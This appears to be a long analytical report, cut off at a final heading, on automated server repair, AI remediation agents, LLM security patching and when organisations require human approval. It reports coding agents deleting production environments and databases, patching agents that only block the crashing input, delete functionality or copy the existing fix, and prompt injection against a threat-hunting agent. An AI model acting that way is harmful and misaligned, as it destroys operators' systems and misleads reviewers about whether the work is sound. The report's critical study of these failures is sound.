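During an experiment, some customers get the worse plan until the result is clear, which typically took a month and in one case 140 days. Narya can put fewer customers on the worse plan by gradually sending more servers to the one that is doing better while still trying the others on a small share. Levy and colleagues estimate that this method would have caused 14.4 percent fewer interruptions than ordinary experiments over two months. The method also helps when conditions change. For one storage fault, doing nothing looked slightly better than migration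 until late March 2020, when migration became the better choice for reasons the engineers never identified.

*Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses causal inference to recommend repairs for Azure servers that are already unhealthy. Causal inference can adjust past records for the fact that different repairs were used for different kinds of failure. But it can adjust only for differences that someone recorded, whereas random assignment also balances the unrecorded ones.

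### What Microsoft reports now

Narya's successor, which began operating in 2024, also predicts failures, blocks new work on the server, migrates customers off it and sends it for repair. If a virtual machine can't migrate automatically, its owner gets a notice to redeploy it by a deadline, so part of the process again depends on a person. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that the system reduced reboots by more than 36 percent, but they don't say what they compared it with.

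When a failure has already happened, Azure starts with the least disruptive repair, escalates if necessary and checks the virtual machine's health before closing the case. *Azure Automated Virtual Machine Recovery* (Baranda, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut average downtime by more than half in 18 months. This is a before-and-after comparison, so better hardware or fewer difficult failures could explain part of the drop. The paper doesn't report how many repairs were unnecessary or made things worse.

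Trying each repair in turn can waste time. *Kernel Dump based Online Repair* (Shaw, 2025) describes failures in which Azure spent up to 26 minutes on failed repairs before concluding that it had to move a customer's work. Azure now copies the state of the operating system's core when it detects a problem and analyses the copy to find the cause, aiming to reach that decision in three minutes. A repair can also restore service without removing the cause, so Azure keeps some servers with a recurring network fault out of general use while engineers study them.

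*Orchestrating Cross-Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* is about faults that customers notice but the operator's monitoring misses. According to its abstract, reboots and similar server repairs leave most production issues for people to handle.

### When healthy servers look broken

A faulty watchdog can do more harm than a faulty server because it can report an error on every computer in a cluster. Autopilot could then restart them all at once. The restarts wouldn't clear the false error, so the computers would fail probation and Autopilot would go on to reinstall them, erasing their disks.

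Autopilot therefore caps the number of machines under repair at any time. Facebook and Narya have similar limits. If the cap were 20 servers in a cluster of 1,000, and each restart took 10 minutes, a faulty watchdog would take more than eight hours to restart the whole cluster. That would give engineers time to notice, but the cap alone wouldn't stop the restarts. The cap also slows genuine repairs. If a power failure left 500 of those servers in need of a restart, restarting them all would take more than four hours.

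A stricter design stops automatic repair once too many machines look broken. Azure had a threshold like this on 29 February 2012, when a leap-year bug made healthy servers look faulty. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* explains that a program in each new virtual machine created a security certificate valid for one year. The program calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year, which gave the nonexistent date 29 February 2013, and then shut down. After three failed attempts of 25 minutes each, the server's software classified the hardware as broken.

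Azure then recreated that server's virtual machines on other servers. The new copies hit the same bug, so those servers looked broken too. Automatic repair spread the failure until clusters reached their thresholds, the first after 75 minutes. The software then stopped repairs and updates in those clusters and left them for staff to investigate.

The staff's own repair caused the next outage. Engineers sent a correction to every server in seven clusters that were partway through an update, doing it all at once instead of in stages. They had tried the correction on one server but hadn't checked whether its virtual machines could use the network. It disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters, including ones that had been working, and it took about five hours to get most of them running again.

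Monitoring software can also mistake a busy server for a broken one. If 100 servers are each 80 percent busy and software removes 20 of them, the other 80 have no spare capacity. They slow down and look broken, so the software may remove them too. Isard warns that this cascade can disable a whole application.

### Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025

AWS had a related problem in October 2025, but it began with software that manages addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into numeric internet addresses. AWS automatically updates DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records as equipment fails or capacity grows.

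AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that direct traffic. A Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which equipment should receive traffic, and three Enactors, each in a separate location, apply the plans. The Enactors work independently so that updates continue if one fails.

Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one Enactor became unusually slow while applying a plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it didn't check again. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them and began deleting old plans. Just then, the slow Enactor replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main entry point in northern Virginia with its old one. The other Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every numeric address for that entry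 point.

None of the three Enactors could repair this, because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked further updates. Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers trace the failure to DNS |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
| 5:28 AM | Some new virtual machines can start again |
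| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 PM | New virtual machines start normally |
| 2:20 PM | The main disruption ends |

DynamoDB was reachable again within three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and some customers' data warehouses weren't available until early the next morning. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy, but AWS had trouble starting new ones because the software that manages its physical servers had lost regular contact with those servers while DynamoDB was down. The software tried to re-establish contact with so many servers that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the management software to clear the queues.

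Google's history suggests a similar difficulty. When software does the daily work, staff lose practice, and the manual controls they would need to do it themselves may no longer exist.

New virtual machines then began entering service before their network settings had arrived. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, use health checks to remove broken equipment, and these checks failed on machines that were otherwise healthy. The load balancers removed machines and restored them as the results changed. This overloaded the checking system and triggered automatic failover, which takes a whole location's equipment out of use. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. Nearly three hours later, engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 PM.

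AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide after the outage and said it would fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans before turning the two systems back on. It also said it was adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit would have reduced the later connection errors but not prevented the original failure, which required only one bad change to one important record. A rule against deleting a plan in use would have been better protection against that failure.

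## What changes when a language model chooses the action or writes the fix?

The AWS programs that deleted DynamoDB's addresses could change DNS records and do little else, so engineers could read the code afterwards and find the steps that went wrong. Narya picks from repair plans that engineers wrote beforehand, and Defender contains attackers with a few named actions. A language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write commands or code that nobody has written before. Engineers call a language model an agent when they connect it to tools, such as a command line, and let it work through several steps by itself.

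Letting a language model choose the action or write the fix is useful because servers keep failing in ways that no rule covers. An agent can read an unfamiliar error message, search the logs and suggest a repair. But this freedom also makes the repair harder to test, undo and limit.

Suppose a program can take five actions on each of 30 services. At ten minutes each, engineers can try all 150 combinations in 25 hours. They would still miss problems that appear only under heavy load, but would know what each action normally does. When an agent writes its own commands, engineers can't list them all in advance, so they can test only a sample, and a newer version of the model may write something different for the same fault.

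Rollback is also harder when a model writes the command. A program that changes a known setting can save the old value first. But if an agent finds a full disk and writes a command that deletes every log older than a week, nobody has prepared a way to reverse it, and recovery depends on whether someone took a snapshot.

Blast radius is also harder to estimate when a model writes the fix. A program can use a map of dependencies to predict which services a restart of the payment service will affect. But a script the model has just written might edit a file that several services share, and the map may not show that connection.

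One compromise is to let the model choose only from a fixed list of actions. The model can still pick the wrong action or the wrong server, so a second program has to check the choice.

### GuardedAct's sandbox

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system whose language model receives a diagnosis, a map of the services and recent measurements, and returns a ranked list of repairs. The possible repairs are to restart a service, stop sending it new work, shift its traffic elsewhere, limit its requests or restore an earlier configuration.

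GuardedAct first tries each repair in a sandbox, a simplified copy of the system in which stand-ins for the real services replay the last five minutes of activity. The sandbox simulates the next 60 seconds and counts a service as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50 percent longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The blast radius, B, covers services within three steps of the target:

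B = sum over those services of traffic weight × share of the simulated time spent degraded

GuardedAct then calculates how safely it could reverse the repair:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B / largest B among the proposals) × (1 − r)

GuardedAct carries out a repair if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise refers the repair to a person. Each type of action has a fixed score, r, for how easily it can be undone, from 0.90 for restoring a configuration to 0.10 for a restart.

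The second formula has a weakness because it compares each proposal with the worst one on the list. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 2 and the worst proposal has 4. The restart scores 0.55 and goes to a person. If the model adds a proposal with a blast radius of 8, the same restart scores 0.78 and runs automatically, although it is no safer. Dividing by a fixed maximum would avoid this.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a social-network application built for experiments. They injected five kinds of fault, 100 times each, and compared four methods. "Collateral damage" is the share of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair.

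| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Collateral damage | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Language model limited to five actions | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

The third row is the most relevant to the choice between a fixed list and free commands. Limiting the model to five actions, without a sandbox, accounted for more than half of the reduction in collateral damage. It also needs the fewest resources of the safeguards. Recovery took 53 seconds on average, compared with 60 under direct control and 61 with GuardedAct, including about 8 for the sandbox.

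GuardedAct's own result is harder to interpret because people helped, and Cai and colleagues don't say how many recoveries came from a person's repair. At a threshold of 0.9, the system sent 80 percent of actions to people and 65 percent of trials still recovered, so people probably made many of those repairs.

Two of their other results seem to conflict. Removing the rollback check cut recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, which they attribute to risky actions running unchecked. Yet when they loosened the check to a threshold of 0.3, so that only 5 percent of actions went to people, recovery rose to 94 percent. It is hard to see why loosening the check would raise recovery if removing it lowers recovery.

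The 500 trials also covered only five faults, each in a known place: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a bad setting and an unreliable network link. The experiment assumed that an earlier diagnosis had found the right service. Finding it took engineers 50 minutes in AWS's 2025 outage and more than five hours at Datadog. GuardedAct can still run a repair on the wrong service if the repair looks harmless in the sandbox.

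A 60-second simulation will also miss damage that appears later. The Azure update that deleted an apparently unused folder would have looked safe in the simulation, but the deletion broke a customer's update much later.

### Separating the proposal from the decision

Dai and colleagues argue that automated repair has focused too much on what to do and too little on whether to do anything. In their system, proposals come from a language model or a list of standard repairs, and a separate program decides whether to run a repair, call a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing.

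The system first discards proposals that exceed any of its risk limits. It estimates uncertainty by measuring how much the predictions of five separately trained models differ on the repair's effects. It then ranks the remaining proposals by likely success, which it estimates partly from the results of the eight most similar past incidents. It runs the best one only if that seems more worthwhile than calling a person.

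In the Train Ticket experiment, a language model whose proposals ran unchecked resolved 72.4 percent of incidents, and 21.4 percent of its repairs failed or made matters worse. The predefined list of repairs resolved 76.1 percent of incidents, and a smaller share of its repairs failed or did harm. In GuardedAct's tests, an unchecked model also did slightly worse than rules that people had written in advance.

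The full system fixed 78.6 percent of incidents, including some that people resolved. When Dai and colleagues removed the risk limits, its false-repair rate rose from 11.2 to 20.1 percent, nearly as high as the rate for the model alone. The decision step therefore produced most of the improvement, but largely by acting less often.

Dai and colleagues trained the system on 8,320 decisions from 1,664 injected faults. A program made those decisions, with no real operators involved, and it chose at random a quarter of the time. Real operators also make mistakes, but their mistakes probably differ from the program's random choices.

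The system also acts by itself more often when the on-call engineers are busy and the diagnosis is clear. It called people in 36.5 percent of decisions, compared with 43.8 percent for a version with a fixed threshold, and made slightly fewer false repairs. This is a sensible use of engineers' time in ordinary weeks, but they are busiest during a large outage, which is when automatic repairs did the most harm at Datadog and AWS. An operator would need a rule that overrides this adjustment when many services fail together.

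### Microsoft's threat-hunting agent

Measurements from systems in daily use are much rarer. The best come from Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which looks for attacker activity that Defender's existing alerts have missed. It has run in customers' networks since February 2026, according to Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender’s AI Hunter*.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents Defender has already flagged. A language model selects which records to search, and the agent arranges the results into a timeline. The model then lists possible explanations, including innocent ones such as routine administration, and looks for evidence for and against each. After two rounds of this, it writes an alert if it has found something new. Other software blocks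 the alert if it lacks evidence or repeats an existing one.

Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 871 correct, a precision of 80.1 percent. Precision was lowest, at 72.9 percent, for the first stage of an attack, when there is little evidence and an unusual sign-in may come from an employee on holiday. The figures cover only graded alerts, and Freitas and Gharib don't say how many went ungraded. Customers may be more likely to grade alerts that annoyed them or helped them stop an attack.

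An alert can include a recommendation to isolate a computer or reset a password, but an analyst decides whether to do it. Security Point Break describes the agent as working without a human in the loop, which is misleading because only the investigation runs that way. Microsoft leaves automatic containment to its attack disruption feature, which follows fixed policies and for which it requires 99 percent precision.

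The different standards make sense because the mistakes do different amounts of harm. At 80.1 percent precision, about 199 of every 1,000 alerts are wrong. If an analyst can dismiss each false alert in 15 minutes, they waste about 50 hours. If the agent isolated 1,000 laptops at the same precision and each mistake lost someone three hours of work, the total would be about 600 hours, and wrongly disabling a single administrator's account could add thousands more. At 99 percent precision, only 10 of the 1,000 isolations would be wrong.

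The agent is also too slow for containment. It takes a median of 28 minutes to investigate a single incident, while Defender isolated the device at QNET 128 seconds after the first alert. The agent spends most of the 28 minutes collecting records, so a faster language model wouldn't help much.

Freitas and Gharib also report 97 percent precision with the newer GPT-5.4, compared with 80.1 percent for GPT-4.1. That is close to Microsoft's bar, but the test used only 10 incidents, all of them complex attacks. Microsoft's experts hid some of the alerts and checked whether the agent could rediscover the activity behind them. Precision will be higher in this test than in everyday use because every incident was a real attack. The agent also found only about two-thirds of the hidden activity.

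A language model that reads security records is also vulnerable because attackers write some of those records. An attacker can name a file or word an email so that the text looks like an instruction to the model. This is called prompt injection. Microsoft restricts the form of the agent's inputs and outputs and filters suspicious text, but Freitas and Gharib report no test of how well this works. A successful attacker can hide or plant an alert if the agent only writes alerts, and could lock out the defenders if it can disable accounts. Enriquez caused such a lockout by triggering Defender's ordinary rules.

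### Patches that stop the crash and leave the fault

Language models also write patches, and in principle an agent could find a vulnerability, fix it, test the fix and release it without a person reading the code. A patching agent usually starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and sometimes a "proof of concept", an input that makes the program crash. The agent edits the code, rebuilds the program and, if it has such an input, tries it again.

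If the program no longer crashes, the agent may have fixed the flaw or may only have blocked the input that triggered it. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from PHP, a programming language for websites. Its range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed if one endpoint was a decimal number and the other an empty list. One possible patch rejects any mixture of types. This stops the crash and passes all of PHP's older tests, but it would break websites that pair a number with a digit stored as text, such as 9.9 and "0", which PHP is supposed to accept.

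PHP's maintainers, the people who look after its code, had added a test for exactly that case when they wrote their own fix. Le and colleagues collected such tests for 112 past bugs in 84 open-source projects and ran them on patches from three Claude models:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the project's older tests | Passed the maintainers' tests for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
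| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. A system that automatically released every patch that stopped the crash would have released all 33. Nearly every patch passed the older tests, so those tests would have caught few of the 33.

Some of the failures may be less serious than they look. A patch can remove the security flaw and still fail a maintainer's test, because the test checks for one particular behaviour and the patch handles an unusual input differently. That isn't a security hole, though it is still a problem for anyone who depends on the old behaviour.

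Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, checked security and behaviour separately. They generated variations on each crashing input, along with harmless inputs, and compared the patched program's output with that of a fix they had checked by hand. Across 11 agents and 213 tasks, 83.1 percent of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3 percent passed every check. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.6 Sol model, stopped 97.2 percent of crashes and properly solved 59.2 percent of tasks. Raising its spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share it properly solved only to 61.5 percent.

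These tasks were harder than average because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. Agents still tended to patch the place where the program crashed. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed another check, 41 added a local safeguard at the crash site, such as a size limit, and left other routes to the same flaw open. In nDPI, a program that classifies network traffic, an agent called Buttercup prevented a crash by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

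A staged rollout may not catch a patch like that. A health gate that counts crashes would record an improvement, because the deleted code can no longer crash. The gate would also have to check that the program still extracts those details, and someone would have to think of that check in advance.

Agents can also score well by finding an existing fix instead of writing one. In Le and colleagues' tests, one agent with web search fetched the maintainers' fix within its first four steps. Another found an earlier version of the fix in the project's history. A sensible programmer would do the same, but the result doesn't show how the agent would handle a new flaw. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists questions for companies to ask vendors, including whether the agent had internet access and whether the score required more than stopping the crash.

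### Attacking each patch before accepting it

A stronger check is to have a second agent attack the patch. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a working attack and another patches the program until the attack fails. The first agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw, and the final patch must block every attack that succeeded along the way. Ordinary software runs the attacks and checks which ones worked, so neither agent judges its own work.

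In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent got past the first patch in 41 percent of runs. Iranmanesh and colleagues then tested the final patches against attacks that neither agent had seen. The patches blocked 84.7 percent of the attacks that the project's official fix stops, compared with 78.1 percent for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single attempt.

The same tests found holes in fixes people had written. Plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archive files for many Java projects, had a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside its intended folder. The maintainers' 2016 fix checked whether a file's path began with the name of that folder. If the folder was called "target", the check also accepted a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL". The maintainers closed the gap more than nine years later. P2Patch blocked 62.5 percent of the attacks that official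 fixes had failed to stop, and the single attempts blocked 42.1 percent.

*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) documents other faulty official fixes. Even so, the 2017 estimates of how often people's security fixes go wrong are far below the agents' failure rates. This comparison isn't fair, because those fixes had already passed a maintainer's review, while the agents' patches were first drafts. None of these experiments compared the faults left in both after review.

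### Six difficult vulnerabilities

The password-manager company 1Password ran a tougher test on flaws disclosed so recently that the models had probably never seen the fixes. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), it chose six, including ones in Linux and Chrome, that required changes in several places. ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts at each flaw. 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which a model had gone looking for the official fix, which left 6,080 patches:

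| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some of the instructions deliberately gave the wrong cause or fix, as a hurried bug report might by mistake. The share of clean fixes rose to 31 percent with correct information and fell to 15 percent with incorrect information. An automated system that passes one model's diagnosis to another model for repair could therefore produce a bad patch if the diagnosis is wrong.

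More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixing the flaw were also fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI to Java programs, both models often wrote patches that neutralised certain characters in a user's text before passing it to an unsafe component. This protection fails if an attacker finds a character that the filter missed. Replacing the component with a restricted version would have removed the danger.

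CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* makes a general claim that the result can't support. The thousands of patches covered only six flaws, chosen because they were difficult, and success varied widely between them. Adding a seventh flaw that models always fixed cleanly would have raised the average success rate by about ten points. 1Password later added that its limits on cost and tools may have held the agents back. The models in all of these tests have stronger successors, so current failure rates are probably lower.

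Low cost helps explain why model-written patches are still in demand. An attempt, including the agent's own testing, cost $2.11 with ChatGPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. Neither figure includes the work of confirming that the patch fixes the vulnerability. Anthropic, which makes Opus, told 1Password that checking patches had fallen behind writing them, and recommended that experts remain the final reviewers for now.

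### Who approves the merge?

A patch takes effect in an open-source project only after a maintainer merges it into the official code. In October 2025, Google announced CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Google reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of the agent's security fixes over six months, and said its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Each fix therefore needed approval from people at Google and then from the project. Google didn't report how many patches either group had rejected, so the 72 accepted fixes can't be compared with 1Password's 26 percent.

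Review takes time, and agents are adding to the queue. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts 97 with confirmed patches, or 6 percent. This figure covers flaws that AI found, whoever wrote the fix, so it doesn't measure how often maintainers accept AI-written code. Many of the reports may also have been only weeks old.

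*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, shipped fixes for Glasswing's flaws as fast as they had shipped earlier fixes, typically within a day of publication. Packaging a finished fix takes much less work than deciding whether it is right.

*Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a system at the author's employer, the Swift Group, in which Claude works through a list of programming tasks. The system can merge a change to the company's code without human approval if the task belongs to an approved category and scores at least 0.83 for confidence. A person must review any change of more than 200 lines. Of ten security tasks, the system completed six by itself, people finished two, and the company closed the other two as a matter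 of policy.

The 0.83 similarity score offers limited protection because it measures only how closely a task's wording matches an entry already on the list. A high score means that the system has identified the task, but the fix may still be wrong. The 200-line limit would also let through many of the failures in this section, since the patch that broke PHP's range function needed only a few lines. The system also runs tests and security scans before it finishes a task, and these do more to catch a bad fix than the similarity score or the line limit.

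### Agents that damaged live systems

The best-known production incident involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows AWS customers their spending, stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption that began after engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Reuters story in The Standard. One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, according to The Decoder. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and users choose which actions it may take alone, an Amazon spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

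Amazon blames user error. It says someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. By its account, the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

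The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records both versions, which are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. A person may have granted the agent too much access, and the agent may then have made a bad choice with it. Amazon doesn't say in its statement what action caused the interruption or who chose it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but most engineers would probably hesitate to delete it to fix a small problem. Peer review is a reasonable response to either cause.

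Other incidents had worse consequences. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. In October, an agent reportedly erased the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, and months of work were lost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

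It is hard to tell how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, so it has a reason to look for such cases, and many companies never publish their accidents. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

A person who watches an agent and can stop it offers some protection during a slow repair, such as restarting servers in batches, but can't supervise a deletion that takes nine seconds. Protection against fast, destructive commands has to be in place beforehand. The company could have given the agent an account that can't delete databases, and kept a backup that the same account can't reach.

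## Where do organisations still require a person's approval, and why?

Many companies that let laptops patch themselves overnight still make an engineer approve any change to a factory controller, the small computer that opens valves or runs a production line. The choice depends on two expected costs. Beattie and colleagues' rule for when to patch extends to other automatic actions, so an organisation should let software act at once if:

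chance the action is wrong × harm of a wrong action < chance of a real attack × harm done during the delay

Take a security patch that software could install tonight, or that could wait a week while somebody tests it. These figures are hypothetical:

| | Office laptop | Factory controller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the patch breaks the machine | 0.2% | 1% |
| Harm if it does | $500 | $2 million |
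| **Expected cost of acting tonight** | **$1** | **$20,000** |
| Chance of an attack during the week | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Harm from the attack | $50,000 | $5 million |
| **Expected cost of waiting** | **$10** | **$5,000** |

The laptop should get the patch tonight, but the controller should wait. An attack would do 100 times as much harm on the controller as on the laptop, but a bad patch would do 4,000 times as much.

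This assumes that the test finds every fault. If it finds only half of them, the week's delay saves $10,000, which is still more than the $5,000 it costs. If the request sits in a queue and nobody runs a test, the delay saves nothing.

The answer can also change quickly. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and can reach the controller from the internet, the chance of an attack might be 2 percent a week. The expected cost of waiting is then $100,000, and the company should patch the controller or disconnect it.

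When the action is isolation, the formula also has to count the disruption caused when the software is right. Cutting off a controller can stop the production line, and the company then loses production even if the attack was real. With a laptop, the loss is a few hours of one person's work.

### How soon attackers use a patch

An attack during the delay has probably become more likely this year. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent. It uses several language models to compare the code of widely used software before and after each patch. It then infers the flaw from the difference, writes an exploit and runs it, with no person involved.

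Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google found the system on an exposed server. Two months earlier, the company had said it hadn't seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind. The targets seem to have been mostly French media, entertainment and education websites. The server held data stolen from victims, so the system worked at least some of the time, but it's impossible to tell from that data how often it failed. Google thinks these attacks are easier to detect because they leave a noisy trail.

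Riley's account of two flaws in PaperCut, a system for managing office printers, gives a better idea of how long organisations have to patch. Security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also used language models hit hundreds of organisations, and in one case the attackers gained domain administrator powers within minutes. A company that took a week to approve the patch would have been too late. But attackers had used the flaws before anyone disclosed them, so even instant patching wouldn't have saved the first victims.

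Some of the other numbers are weaker evidence for fast patching. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it, so there is no patch to approve, and the increase is a better argument for automatic containment. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October patches for two PHP flaws, but Otto reports that most didn't work.

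Companies also have more fixes to deal with. Microsoft's July 2026 release was the largest up to then, although counts of it differ. Krebs on Security (2026) put it at "at least 570". In *Microsoft’s July Patch Tuesday reveals 622 vulnerabilities*, Barnett (2026), an engineer at the security company Rapid7, says Microsoft published 622, excluding browser flaws. A third researcher got 621 and said that how to count them was "anyone's guess", according to iTnews' *Microsoft's July security patch fest brings on the 'bug apocalypse'* (2026). The two lower counts presumably leave out some entries on Microsoft's list. Adding 480 flaws in the browser engine that Microsoft Edge uses takes the total past 1,000. September's release was larger than any of the July counts that exclude the browser.

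A longer list of flaws doesn't mean more approvals, though. Windows had 416 of the July flaws, and an administrator accepts or refuses the monthly package for each Windows version as a whole. An ordinary IT department can't test hundreds of fixes one by one, and refusing a package now leaves many more flaws unpatched.

### Hutchins's objection

Security companies use figures like these to sell automatic defences. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, objects that attacks have been automatic for decades. In 1988, the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, SQL Slammer doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached nearly every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds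 of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

He also argues that most criminals have little reason to build anything with AI, because they can buy ready-made attack services. The press spent weeks covering PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack. He thinks well-known preventive measures, none of which need AI, stop even the fastest attacks.

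Hutchins wrote this in September, before Google's report. The report weakens his claim that attackers have mostly not adopted generative AI, but one system doesn't show that most attackers now use it. His history is sound, but it supports automatic blocking as much as prevention, because no analyst could have approved a response to Slammer fast enough to matter.

Defenders also had months to prepare for Slammer and WannaCry. Microsoft released a patch for Slammer's flaw about six months before the worm appeared, and one for WannaCry's about two months before. A company that took three weeks to test and approve those patches was safe from both worms. Against the PaperCut campaign, it would have had four days. So attacks don't necessarily spread faster than they did in 2003, but in some cases there is less time between patch and attack, which is when approval has to happen.

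Hutchins is right about prevention. A controller with no internet connection is less likely to be attacked during a week's delay, so the company can wait for an engineer. His advice may therefore be most useful to the organisations that most want to keep requiring a person's approval.

### Factories, hospitals and sign-in servers

Engineers who look after industrial equipment usually test a patch on a spare controller first. Installing it on the working controller may mean a restart, so they then wait for a maintenance window, a planned period when the process is stopped anyway. Some plants stop only once or twice a year. In the meantime, the engineers rely on compensating controls, which make the flaw harder to exploit without removing it. They might block a network port, switch off the vulnerable feature or end remote access.

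In the example above, waiting costs $5,000 a week, so after four weeks it has cost as much as the risk of installing the patch untested. A firewall rule that cuts the chance of an attack by 90 percent would lower this to $500 a week, so the organisation could delay the patch for 40 weeks. The rule would have to keep working throughout, and someone would have to remember why it is there.

Patching this equipment also takes a lot of clerical work. Electricity companies have to track announcements from several vendors, decide which patches apply to substation equipment, and document each step, according to Doble's *NERC CIP-007-6 Patch Management in Real-World OT Environments*. Doble sells services to those companies, so it has an interest in describing the work as difficult.

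Hospitals generally depend on a medical device's maker to test patches. A technician can see that an infusion pump starts after a patch, but can't easily confirm that it still delivers the right dose. Once the patch has been tested, someone has to install it when no patient is connected. In the meantime, the hospital can put the pump on a separate network that reaches only the systems it needs. Automatic isolation is dangerous in hospitals even when a device really has been compromised, because cutting off a patient monitor could stop its alarms from reaching the nurses' station.

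For servers that handle sign-ins, delaying a patch and installing a faulty one can both do serious harm. One of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting in July was in Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software that lets people use one sign-in for many systems, according to Tenable's *Microsoft’s July 2026 Patch Tuesday addresses 569 CVEs* (2026). But April's Windows update had made some domain controllers, the servers that check passwords, restart repeatedly. Most large companies run several domain controllers, so they can patch one, check that people can still sign in, and then patch the others. This takes hours and gives most of the protection of a longer test. Some companies also exempt important accounts from automatic containment, against Microsoft's advice.

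### What the rules require

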